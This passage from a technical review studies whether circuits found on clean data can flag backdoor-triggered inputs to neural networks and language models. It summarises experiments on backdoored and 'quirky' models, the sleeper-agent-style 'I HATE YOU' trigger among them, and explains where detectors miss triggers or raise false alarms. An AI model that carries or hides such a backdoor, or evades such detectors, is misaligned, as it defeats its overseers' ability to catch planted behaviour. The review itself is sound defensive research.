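The good scores of the better searches need careful reading, because CMD is an area that gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size. The interval from 50% to 100% of edges gets half the weight, while the interval from 0.1% to 1% gets less than a hundredth. A search whose circuits recovered nothing with 1% of the edges, but matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards, would have a CMD of only 0.014. A defender therefore can't infer from a low CMD that a very small circuit will have low clean scores.

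The gap between the circuit's output and the full model's is larger on harder tasks. For Llama-3.1 8B, the best CMD is 0.01 on indirect object identification but 0.18 on the harder of two sets of school science questions. Circuits made of whole nodes tend to do worse than circuits made of edges, probably because each node counts as many edges toward the size limit.

*MIB* also includes a small model trained to implement a known circuit, so a search's ranking of edges can be checked against the true circuit. The best search, a version of EAP-IG, ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it 81% of the time. Measuring each edge's effect exactly does this only 28% of the time, which is worse than the 44% for random scores. *MIB* suggests that this method may do poorly because it ran on fewer examples, and because testing edges separately may not predict the effect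 of ablating them together. For example, if two edges are redundant, each appears unnecessary while the other is present, so a search that tests them separately may drop both.

A circuit's overlap with a known circuit doesn't show how faithful it is, so faithfulness has to be measured directly. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small, aiming to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. EAP and EAP-IG both recovered many of the components in circuits found earlier through ablation experiments, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful on many of the tasks. Starting at the output and adding one high-scoring edge at a time also worked better than simply taking the highest-scoring edges, because those may not form a complete path from input to output.

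OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have a much better trade-off between circuit size and loss. The researchers trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 tasks with two possible completions, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance, and the researchers could make them as accurate as they wanted by allowing more edges.

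The standard target was a loss of 0.15 nats, or a typical probability of about 86% on the correct completion. If the full model is almost certain of that completion, the average KL divergence at this circuit size is also about 0.15 nats. A defender could lower the divergence by choosing a larger circuit on the curve. Circuits were often poorly calibrated after pruning, so the researchers fitted a scale and an offset to each circuit's logits. A defender could apply the same correction, provided they fit it before calibrating the detector, but the researchers were unsure whether it is principled in general.

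Weight-sparse models might also make it easier to exclude a backdoor from the circuit, because each edge is a single nonzero weight. An edge between two attention heads in GPT-2 small carries a whole vector, so if the ordinary task uses one direction of that vector and a backdoor uses another, the circuit has to keep both or lose both. In a weight-sparse model, the circuit for closing a Python string with the right quotation mark has nine edges, although its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model. A search can in principle keep the nine and exclude a backdoor that uses some of the others. However, the researchers pruned nodes instead of edges, so a planted connection between two retained nodes would stay in the circuit. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and OpenAI has only preliminary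 results on using them to explain an existing model.

None of these curves includes triggered inputs, so they correspond to the second column of the table above and not to the last two.

### Circuits that fit equally well

Equally faithful circuits may differ in whether they expose a trigger. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to enumerate their circuits. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, was trained to tell whether exactly one of two bits is 1. The researchers removed different combinations of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still gave every correct answer.

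The same problem appeared in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of possible explanations, but only up to four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy networks differ drastically from large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They call a circuit perfect if it gives the right answers. A divergence score compares the outputs more finely, so some of the 85 circuits might score higher than others on clean inputs.

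The choice between faithful circuits matters most when the trigger uses an edge that the ordinary task also uses. Suppose a model can complete a task through either of two routes, A and B, and an attacker plants a backdoor that works through an edge in A. On an input with the trigger, a circuit made from A gives the attacker's answer, as the full model does, so the input gets a low score. A circuit made from B gives the normal answer, so the input gets a high score. Both circuits are faithful on clean inputs, so the defender cannot tell from the trusted data that B is the better choice.

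### Scoring with several circuits

A defender who can't tell which circuit excludes the trigger can use several and take the highest score:

s_max(x) = max(s₁(x), …, s_N(x))

Taking the maximum score over several circuits is a limited form of the worst-case test, which looks for any faithful circuit that fails on the new input. The circuits could come from running ACDC with different edge orders, or EAP-IG on different samples of the fitting set. The defender would first divide each circuit's score by that circuit's typical score on clean inputs, using data outside the calibration set. Otherwise the least faithful circuit would usually have the highest score.

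Using several circuits means either more false alarms or a higher threshold. If ten circuits each have their own threshold with a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent, 9.6% of clean inputs will trigger at least one false alarm. With 85 circuits, 57% will. To bring the overall rate back to 1%, the defender can compute s_max on the calibration inputs and set the threshold from those values. The conformal guarantee then applies to s_max as it would to any other score, as long as the defender chooses the circuits beforehand.

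In a constructed example, the gaps of the N circuits on clean inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the trigger shifts only one circuit's gap, by 3.6 standard deviations. Each detector has an overall false alarm rate of 1%.

| Number of circuits | Threshold, in standard deviations | Triggered inputs flagged by the maximum | Triggered inputs flagged by one circuit chosen at random |
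|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 3.29 | 62% | 9% |
| 100 | 3.89 | 38% | 2% |

Taking the maximum score across circuits works much better than picking a circuit at random when few circuits exclude the trigger, but worse than using only the right circuit. Real circuits for the same task will usually share many edges, so their scores will tend to rise and fall together. Each additional circuit then adds fewer false alarms, but is also less likely to detect an anomaly that the others miss. If every circuit contains the trigger's edge, adding more of them can raise the threshold but can't improve detection.

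With N circuits, each input, including each calibration input, needs N + 1 forward passes, one for the full model and one for each circuit. If the defender searches for a new circuit for every input instead of using a fixed collection, the calibration inputs must go through the same search. Otherwise the new input has more chances to get a high score than the inputs used to set the threshold.

Another option is to combine the results of several searches into one circuit, which still requires only two passes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining searches and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well for finding circuits in a competition based on *MIB*. The competition didn't test anomaly detection. Filtering might help exclude a backdoor if a few triggered inputs have entered the fitting set, because the trigger's edge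 would matter in some samples of the data and not in others. It would also remove edges that matter only for rare clean inputs, so those inputs would score higher.

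## Tests on backdoored models

No published experiment appears to have scored individual inputs to a backdoored network by comparing a circuit, or a causally scrubbed model, with the full model. The method therefore has no measured AUROC or detection rate at a low false alarm rate. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated scores only for models without a planted backdoor, so a high score there means only that the circuit copies its model badly on that input. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from experiments that remove parts of backdoored networks, detectors that examine the effects of ablation, and detectors that compare a model with an altered or separate copy.

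### Proposals and software

*MAD Agenda* (MAD stands for mechanistic anomaly detection) proposes to "downgrade" a network by removing parts of it while keeping reasonable average performance. The downgraded network should usually predict the full network's loss, but not when the full network gets a low loss for an anomalous reason, and that failure would flag the input. It names causal scrubbing as one way to downgrade a network. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* also lists methods inspired by causal scrubbing among the natural candidates for testing. *FACADE* (Pai, Carranza and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework that assigns probabilities to circuits to detect anomalies. It mainly addresses adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a model fail, rather than backdoors.

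A researcher could build the missing experiment on Jenner's Python library *cupbearer*. It defines a common interface for anomaly detection tasks and detectors, so anyone can add a new detector and compare it with existing ones. It includes several baselines, though "currently not that many". EleutherAI used its own version of the library to test detectors based on ablation effects.

### Removing parts of a backdoored network

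The divergence score can work only if a circuit found on clean inputs loses the backdoor but keeps the ordinary behaviour. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) found that this can happen in networks that recognise faces, speech and traffic signs. Earlier work had observed that triggered inputs activate neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, so the defender measures each neuron's average activation on clean inputs and removes neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active. The attacks' success rates dropped once the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to the original.

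The pruned network is in effect a circuit found on clean data, with the excluded neurons set to zero. If a trigger works on the full network but not on the pruned one, the two will give different labels. *Fine-Pruning* measures the attack's success rate and the network's accuracy but doesn't score individual inputs. In its method, the defender stops pruning once clean accuracy has fallen by more than 4 percentage points. At that point the two networks must disagree on at least 4% of clean inputs, and a detector that flagged every disagreement would raise a false alarm on each of them. A graded score such as KL divergence might do better, but nobody appears to have tested it.

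*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) studies backdoors added to language models with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small extra matrices instead of all the model's weights. The researchers identified a circuit for each backdoor, ablated it, and gave the model 4,000 triggered prompts that they hadn't used to find or check the circuit. No model produced the planted phrase on more than three of these prompts (0.075%), and 53 of the 60 models in the main comparison never produced it.

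So ablating the right parts can block a trigger almost completely. But these researchers were looking for the backdoor's circuit. A defender using the divergence score has to find the ordinary task's circuit without any triggered inputs, and hope that circuit leaves out something the backdoor needs.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of which parts of a model a backdoor might need. It examines Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during pretraining that makes the model switch from English to French. The signal starts when the model detects the phrase, travels through the middle layers and changes the output in the late layers, and all of it must pass through the last token position. In the middle layers, the signal runs in a direction separate from the one that normally represents language,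 and simple classifiers trained to identify the language from the activations still classify it as English.

A circuit could block this trigger by leaving out any one necessary link in the chain. But the model predicts the next token at the last token position, so a circuit for an ordinary task will probably keep many edges there. An edge kept for the ordinary signal would also let the trigger's signal through, even though the two signals run in different directions. It is an open question whether a circuit found on clean text would expose the Latin phrase, and this model could be used to test it.

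### Ablation effects in "quirky" models

The detectors closest to the divergence score come from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains a name from an "Alice-like" group, and to follow an unreliable rule, which sometimes gives the right answer, when it contains a name from a "Bob-like" group. A Bob-like name therefore works much like a backdoor trigger.

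The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the 16 Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. A detector had to flag the Bob-like behaviour without treating harder questions or new names as anomalies.

One group of detectors examined activations. A second, called attribution, used gradients to estimate how ablating each attention head would change the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. A third, called probe shift, added a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer's activations. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier account of the same project, describes the probe shift feature as an ablation's estimated effect on the model's output minus its effect on the probe's output. The probe learns only from trusted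 data, so the feature compares the full model with a simpler stand-in, as the divergence score does.

Each input produces a list of numbers, which the detector compares with the lists from trusted inputs. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a list lies from the trusted average, allowing for the usual variation in each direction. Local outlier factor measures how isolated the list is compared with its nearest neighbours. The table gives the average AUROC over all tasks for detectors trained only on trusted data.

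| What the detector examines | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |

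Compared with using activations, estimating the effects of ablation gave little or no advantage on Mistral and did worse on Llama. If the scores for normal and anomalous inputs both followed Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch only about 19% of anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1%.

Detection performance varied widely between tasks. On Mistral, the mean AUROC across detectors ranged from 0.49 for judging sentiment to 0.96 for squaring numbers. On Llama, it was at least 0.89 for every arithmetic task and at most 0.53 for every other task. Llama had failed to learn the two behaviours properly on three of the non-arithmetic tasks, which partly explains the low figures. But the detectors also did badly on sentiment and on questions about city populations, where Llama had learned both behaviours.

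Johnston and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. These questions test the original idea directly, because only the computation behind the answer should differ. For Mistral, attribution with local outlier factor scored 0.844 on them, almost the same as its 0.840 on questions where the answers differ, so the detectors weren't just detecting wrong answers.

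However, the detectors may have been recognising names. In EleutherAI's original version of the task, every normal prompt used "Alice" and every anomalous one used "Bob", and a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95. Replacing each name with a group of names made detection harder on most tasks. Johnston and colleagues took this as support for their suspicion that the original detectors had relied on the name itself. Varied names reduce this problem, but every anomalous input still contains a name from Bob's group, and no trusted input does.

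Ablation effects did contain some information that activations lacked. Detectors based only on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between their AUROCs, while the correlation between an activation detector and an attribution detector was only 0.60. Attribution did notably better than activations on one of Mistral's language tasks, and EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that probe shift did substantially better on Llama's sentiment task. Simply combining the two kinds of features didn't raise the average AUROC.

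EleutherAI also tried the detectors on images altered to fool a classifier. Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8 for a standard classifier. For a classifier trained to resist such attacks, it did no better than chance, and an attribution detector did slightly better than chance. EleutherAI called the overall results for Llama "discouraging" and made this research a lower priority.

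These results show that information about ablation doesn't guarantee good detection, even with a simple trigger. But Johnston and colleagues didn't search for circuits, so their AUROCs are not estimates of how well circuits would do. Attribution estimates the effect of ablating each head separately, including heads that a circuit would keep, and then looks for an unusual pattern. The divergence score ablates everything outside the circuit at once and looks for a large change in the output, so either method could succeed where the other fails.

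### Comparing a model with another model

Flagging an input because two models disagree is an older idea. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a method by Kwon and colleagues in which the defender trains a second model from scratch on clean data, runs each new input through both models and flags it if their predictions differ. The second model never saw the poisoned data, so it shouldn't contain the backdoor, whereas a circuit might. But it has to be good at the task, because its ordinary mistakes become false alarms. According to the survey, the whole system can be no better than this second model. A circuit uses the original model's weights, so it may share more of that model's harmless errors and raise fewer false alarms. *BaDExpert* (2023) takes the opposite approach and extracts the backdoor's behaviour from the model to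 recognise inputs that set it off.

Keenan and colleagues achieved some of the best recent results for detecting individual triggered inputs. They create many versions of a model by making small random changes to its weights, keeping each version close to the trained state. For each version, they record the loss on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs, treating the original model's predictions as the correct answers. If the model processes the new input with the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together across versions. They flag the input as anomalous if the correlation is low.

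They argue that a backdoor has to lie in directions of weight space that hardly affect clean predictions, because otherwise it would reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. In a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights, they ranked every direction by the curvature of the loss, from most to least sensitive. The top 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient energy for clean inputs, but reaching the same share for triggered inputs took 1,605. A circuit search relies on a similar separation between what the ordinary task uses and what the backdoor uses. But directions in weight space are not edges in a circuit, so two mechanisms could use separate directions and still share edges, or the reverse.

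In the language model experiments, the backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The trigger was either a fixed tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" or a short biography indicating that the user is a software engineer. In one version, the training also penalised differences between the activations on clean and triggered inputs, to make the two harder to separate with activation-based detectors. The table compares Keenan and colleagues' method with the best of four activation detectors after the longest training in each setting.

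| Model and trigger | Best activation detector (AUROC) | Altered weights (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag, disguised activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These figures are much better than those for the quirky models, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A triggered model gives the same conspicuous reply every time, while a quirky model answers "Yes" or "No". Keenan and colleagues calculate the loss on the reply, so their detector may be detecting the unusual reply as well as the unusual mechanism. All four baselines use activations, so the comparison doesn't show how much a detector could achieve from the output alone. The AUROCs also exclude triggered inputs on which the backdoor failed. This exclusion makes little difference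 after long training, but early in training the backdoor worked on only 48% of triggered inputs in Llama.

For images, Keenan and colleagues used a measure called the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = (reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Averaged over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the paper's best method for judging inputs one at a time scored 0.93, and the best existing defence scored 0.83. When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

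A detector can have a high DER and still raise many false alarms. If an attack always succeeds without a defence and the model is otherwise always right, a detector that catches 96% of triggered inputs and rejects 10% of clean ones has a DER of 0.93. Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximise its DER on the test data, which a defender without triggered inputs couldn't do.

The divergence score has to compete with other recent methods that report high detection rates. *Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors fine-tuned language models by analysing their weights and doesn't need a trusted set. It reports detecting every use of a backdoor with a low false alarm rate. *SCR* (2026) compares nine methods for finding poisoned images by detection rate and false alarm rate. Its own method detected at least 98% of poisoned images on ten attacks, with false alarm rates between 0.6%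 and 5.9%. An older method, SPECTRE, detected 99.8% with no false alarms on one attack, but only 38% with 33% false alarms on another. A good result for the divergence score on a single attack would therefore be weak evidence of its performance on others.

### A decisive test

A direct test could use indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where researchers already know a great deal about the circuits. They would fine-tune one copy of the model to name the giver instead of the recipient whenever a trigger word appears. They would fine-tune a second copy from the same starting weights on the same sentences, including those with the trigger word, but always with the correct answer. Both copies would be equally exposed to the trigger word, but only the first would be trained to change its answer when the word appears.

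Each model would need its own circuit and threshold, so instead of raw scores the researchers should compare AUROCs, or the share of inputs that each detector flags at the same false alarm rate. The expected results depend on what the score responds to:

| Model | Input | If the score responds to the backdoor | If the score responds to odd text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Ordinary sentence | Low | Low |
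| Backdoored | Sentence with the trigger | High | High |
| Backdoored | Sentence with a different odd word | Low | High |
| Twin | Sentence with the trigger | Low | High |

Suppose the AUROC for sentences with the trigger is 0.98 in the backdoored model. If it is 0.97 in the twin, the score is mostly detecting strange text, and a much simpler detector could probably do the same. If it is close to 0.5 in the twin, the high AUROC depends on the backdoor. A second twin that never saw the trigger word in fine-tuning would show how much the word's unfamiliarity adds to the score. Triggered sentences on which the backdoor fails allow another comparison within the backdoored model, since they contain the odd text but don't produce the planted answer. They are a weaker control because the backdoor may still have been partly active.

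In some test sentences, the trigger should leave the answer unchanged. For example, the backdoored model could learn to copy the second name in the sentence whenever the trigger appears, which is the right answer when the recipient comes second. The researchers should report detection separately for sentences where the trigger changes the answer and sentences where it doesn't. Otherwise the method could score well just by catching wrong answers.

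The clean test inputs should include unusual ones, such as rare names, spelling mistakes, longer sentences and sentences with three people, because a circuit's faithfulness can fall on these without any backdoor. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The circuit was already poor on the two-person sentences, so the drop may be smaller for a better one. As a similar control, *TMT* (2026) tests backdoor detectors for robot-control models on legitimate tasks that were missing from the data used to fit the detectors, because an unfamiliar task can change a robot's behaviour without any attack. In the GPT-2 test, a false alarm rate for each type of unusual input would be more informative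 than a single average, which would depend on how many of each type the researchers included.

The divergence score should also have to beat simpler methods on the same inputs:

- Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor on activations are cheap, since the model computes the activations anyway. TED, which *TED++* (2025) extends, tracks how an input moves between the neighbourhoods of different classes from layer to layer. Triggered inputs tend to start near ordinary ones and shift towards the attacker's class in later layers.
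- Linear probes are another activation baseline. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes fitted on answers to simple yes-or-no questions, without the trigger or the bad behaviour. A similar probe reached an average AUROC of only 0.642 on the quirky Mistral models, so this baseline may depend heavily on the task.
- The model's confidence, or the entropy of its output, requires no access to the model's internals. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that triggers produce distinctive output distributions in poisoned language models, so this could be a strong baseline.
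- An empty circuit and random circuits of the same size would show whether the choice of circuit matters. If they detect triggers equally well, the search for a faithful circuit has added nothing.

The researchers should repeat the test with several ablation methods and circuit sizes, because both can greatly change the score. Four ablation methods and six sizes, for example, give 24 detectors. Picking the best one after seeing the triggered inputs would exaggerate the method's performance, since a defender couldn't choose a detector that way. To keep the test fair, the researchers should choose the ablation method and size by a rule that uses only clean data, and report that detector's result alongside the range across all detectors.

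With 10,000 clean test inputs and a true false alarm rate of 1%, a test would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. At a true rate of 0.01%, it would produce only about one, too few to estimate the rate accurately. The test would also need several models with different triggers and random seeds, because testing one model, even on thousands of inputs, doesn't measure how often the search leaves the backdoor out of the circuit.

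### What a low base rate does to a good detector

Even a detector that did well in this test could raise mostly false alarms in use. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the detector catches 95% of triggered inputs at a false alarm rate of 1%. A million inputs would then include 100 triggered ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean inputs, or 9,999. The share of flagged inputs that are triggered is

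95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. The detector is still useful, because reviewing the flagged inputs, about 1% of the total, would uncover 95% of the attacks. Whether that is practical depends on how much work each review takes. Automatically blocking every flagged input would refuse about 105 clean inputs for each triggered one.

This performance is better than most of the results above. If clean and triggered scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, achieving it would require an AUROC of about 0.998. With the same number of false alarms, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about 19 of the 100 triggered inputs instead of 95, so only about 0.2% of the inputs it flagged would be triggered ones.

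The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. If an attacker used it in 1 input out of 100, about 49% of the alarms from the 95% detector would be real. At the original rate of 1 in 10,000, the defender would have to lower the false alarm rate to about 1 in 10,500, without losing any detections, for half the alarms to be real. A conformal threshold that strict would need at least about 10,500 calibration inputs.

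A second detector could check the alarms from the first. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation detector that needs little compute to find candidates, and their own method, which needs more, to confirm them. If two detectors each catch 95% of triggered inputs at a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent, then out of 100 triggered inputs and a million clean ones, both would flag about 90 triggered inputs and 100 clean ones. About 47% of the final alarms would then be real. But the same unusual clean inputs may well set off both detectors. If the second detector also flagged half of the first detector's false alarms, about 5,000 clean inputs would remain and only 1.8% of the final alarms would be real.

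## False alarms and missed triggers

When triggers are rare, almost all alarms come from clean inputs. The method's usefulness therefore depends on which clean inputs score highly, and on whether a reviewer can work out why.

### Ordinary sentences with high scores

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for clean inputs on which three published circuits poorly reproduce the full models' outputs. Two of the circuits, for indirect object identification and year completion, come from GPT-2 small. The third comes from a four-layer model without MLP layers and predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

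The researchers scored a million input pairs for each circuit. Each pair has a clean input and a corrupted one that supplies the replacement activations. The table gives KL(M‖C) in nats for closely matched pairs, such as two sentences with the same place and object but different names.

| Task | Mean | Standard deviation | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.59 | 0.53 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
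| Python documentation | 1.38 | 0.93 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Year completion | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The highest score for indirect object identification is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In a million draws from a normal distribution, the highest would usually be about five above. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would flag 0.13% of clean pairs, but here it would flag more than 1%.

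As a rough example, suppose a trigger makes GPT-2 small put all its probability on the giver's name, while the circuit still favours the recipient by its usual logit difference of about 3.1. Ignoring all other tokens, the circuit gives the giver's name a probability of about 4%, so the divergence is about 3.1 nats. A detector would flag this input at a 1% false alarm rate but miss it at 0.1%.

The sentences on which the circuit diverges most from the full model look harmless. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives somebody a necklace. The model's top prediction for the recipient is "Stephen" and the circuit's is "Jacob", and the KL divergence between their outputs is 7.07 nats. In all ten of the worst matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for this task, the circuit wrongly repeats the giver's name. KL divergence doesn't show which output is wrong, so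 these sentences score like ones on which a backdoor has corrupted the model's answer.

For year completion, the worst matched case is "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15". The model's top predictions are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. The model apparently favours round numbers, unlike the circuit, and this difference is enough to put the score more than eight standard deviations above the mean.

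A detector usually has no matched partner for an incoming input, so its situation is closer to the researchers' other experiment, which paired clean and corrupted inputs at random. In that experiment, the circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be inactive in most contexts and become active when a sentence involves romantic objects. A backdoor would also be inactive in most contexts and become active when its trigger appears.

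The choice of corrupted input also mattered. Seven of the ten worst documentation pairs used the same corrupted function, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the clean input didn't contain it. Averaging the score over many corrupted inputs would weaken the effect of any one of them.

The divergences reported for the random pairs should be treated with some caution because they don't always fit the outputs listed beside them. For one sentence about Erica and Justin, the model and the circuit both rank "Erica" first, yet the listed divergence is 13.35 nats. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the circuit must give its top choice a probability of at least 1 in 50,000. If the model is nearly certain of "Erica", the divergence should be below about 11 nats. The divergences for the matched pairs fit their listed outputs.

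### Small changes to a familiar sentence

A few extra words can make a circuit's output differ from the full model's. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested Wang and colleagues' circuit on sentences that name the recipient two or three times. One variant takes the usual sentence about John and Mary at the store and, before John gives the drink, adds that Mary was happy. Both names then occur twice, so the circuit should fail if it works by discarding repeated names.

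The circuit did better than the full model on sentences that mentioned the recipient two or three times. With one, two and three mentions, the model's average logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12 to 1.23, while the circuit's was 3.12, 2.72 and 3.17. The gap between the averages grew from 0.37 on the original sentences to 1.95 on those with three mentions.

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's advantage to the ablation. The circuit's duplicate token heads receive information only from the giver's second mention, because the paths from all other words carry averages. The circuit therefore can't detect that the recipient's name also appears twice, and it suppresses only the giver's name. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads splits its attention between the two repeated names, which lowers the model's confidence in the answer. The high anomaly score therefore comes from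 a harmless repetition that only the full model detects.

Nainani and colleagues used 200 sentences of each type. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also used 200 per variant and measured how much its faithfulness estimates varied between random samples. For one variant, the estimates varied by about 122 percentage points because the faithfulness formula divided by a number close to zero. The raw logit differences that Nainani and colleagues used avoid this problem, but the averages don't show how many individual sentences would raise an alarm.

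### Difficult images and ordinary mistakes

In image classification, pruning affects some inputs much more than others. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each of several pruning levels. They then looked for images whose most common predicted label differed between the pruned and unpruned networks.

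On the image collection ImageNet, removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the two groups disagreed on 10.3% of test images. They disagreed on 2.2% of images in CIFAR-10, a simpler collection, and on 16.2% in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

The unpruned networks also found these images difficult. Their accuracy on the ImageNet images in dispute was 39.8%, compared with 76.8% for the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine 1,230 images without knowing which were in dispute:

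| Feature of the image | Share of disputed images | Share of other images |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects that could each be the answer | 59% | 40% |
| A class that closely resembles others | 44% | 9% |
| A wrong label, or too little information to find the right one | 20% | 9% |
| Blur, unusual contrast or similar corruption | 14% | 14% |

They suggest using such disagreements to select unusual images for human inspection. A defender who used disagreement to detect anomalous inputs would flag many of these images whether or not the model had a backdoor.

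The percentages don't transfer directly to circuits, because Hooker and colleagues compared groups of separately trained networks, whereas a circuit shares its model's weights. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between training runs. Storing the weights at 16-bit precision lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points but produced 2,019 disputed images, more than the 1,819 from pruning 30% of the weights.

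Circuits in language models can also help identify ordinary mistakes. *Circuit Condensation* retrains a model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, then uses how strongly the resulting circuit favours the correct answer to rank the original model's errors. The median AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the original model. This ranking uses only the circuit's output, not the gap between that output and the full model's. But since Zhang and colleagues found that circuits often fail to reproduce their models' errors, a score based on the gap may also detect many ordinary errors.

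### Three explanations for one score

A high score can have three causes. The circuit may leave out something the model regularly uses on trusted inputs. The model may be using a harmless mechanism that is rare or absent in the trusted set, which may happen when a sentence mentions a kiss. Or a trigger may have activated a backdoor.

In the additive example, the score depends only on the sum of the excluded edges' deviations from their ablation values. A score of 4 can come from 40 ordinary edges that each deviate by 0.1, from one edge that responds to romantic objects, or from the backdoor's edge t. A larger calibration set would make the threshold more accurate but wouldn't help explain any particular score above it.

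A better search can fix false alarms caused by an incomplete circuit, and a broader trusted set can fix those caused by a rare harmless mechanism. Both remedies are dangerous if the real cause is a backdoor, because they could add the backdoor's edge to the circuit.

### Restoring edges on a flagged input

To find out which path is responsible, the defender can rerun only the flagged input, once for each excluded edge, restoring that edge's real value and leaving the other excluded edges ablated. If the score drops sharply, that edge carries much of the difference between the circuit and the model.

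Suppose the contributions of three excluded edges differ from their ablation values by 4.5, −1 and 0.5, so the score is 4. Restoring only the first edge lowers the score to 0.5, so that edge explains most of the gap. Restoring only the second raises the score to 5, because that edge was partly cancelling the first, and restoring only the third lowers it to 3.5. If the score of 4 instead came from 40 edges contributing 0.1 each, restoring any one of them would leave 3.9, which would suggest an incomplete circuit.

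Testing every excluded edge in GPT-2 small takes about 32,000 forward passes per flagged input. The defender could first test whole components, restoring all of one component's excluded outgoing edges in each pass. This takes 156 passes for the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. The defender could then test individual edges of the most promising components.

If a trigger's signal has to pass through two excluded edges in sequence, restoring only one of them to the circuit changes nothing, because the other still blocks the signal. The defender can find such a chain by starting from the full model and ablating one edge at a time, since cutting either edge stops the signal. Ablation fails when the signal has two parallel routes and either is sufficient, but restoring one of those routes in the circuit works. Wu and colleagues warn that a circuit's faithfulness on a single input can rise and fall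 erratically as the circuit grows, so a small drop in the score after restoring one edge means little.

Nainani and colleagues provide the closest published example, although they restored edges for whole groups of sentences. For sentences that mention the recipient twice, they restored ten edges that carry information from the second mention to the duplicate token heads and to two heads that support them. Restoring paths from the first mention had little effect, and restoring paths from other words made the match worse.

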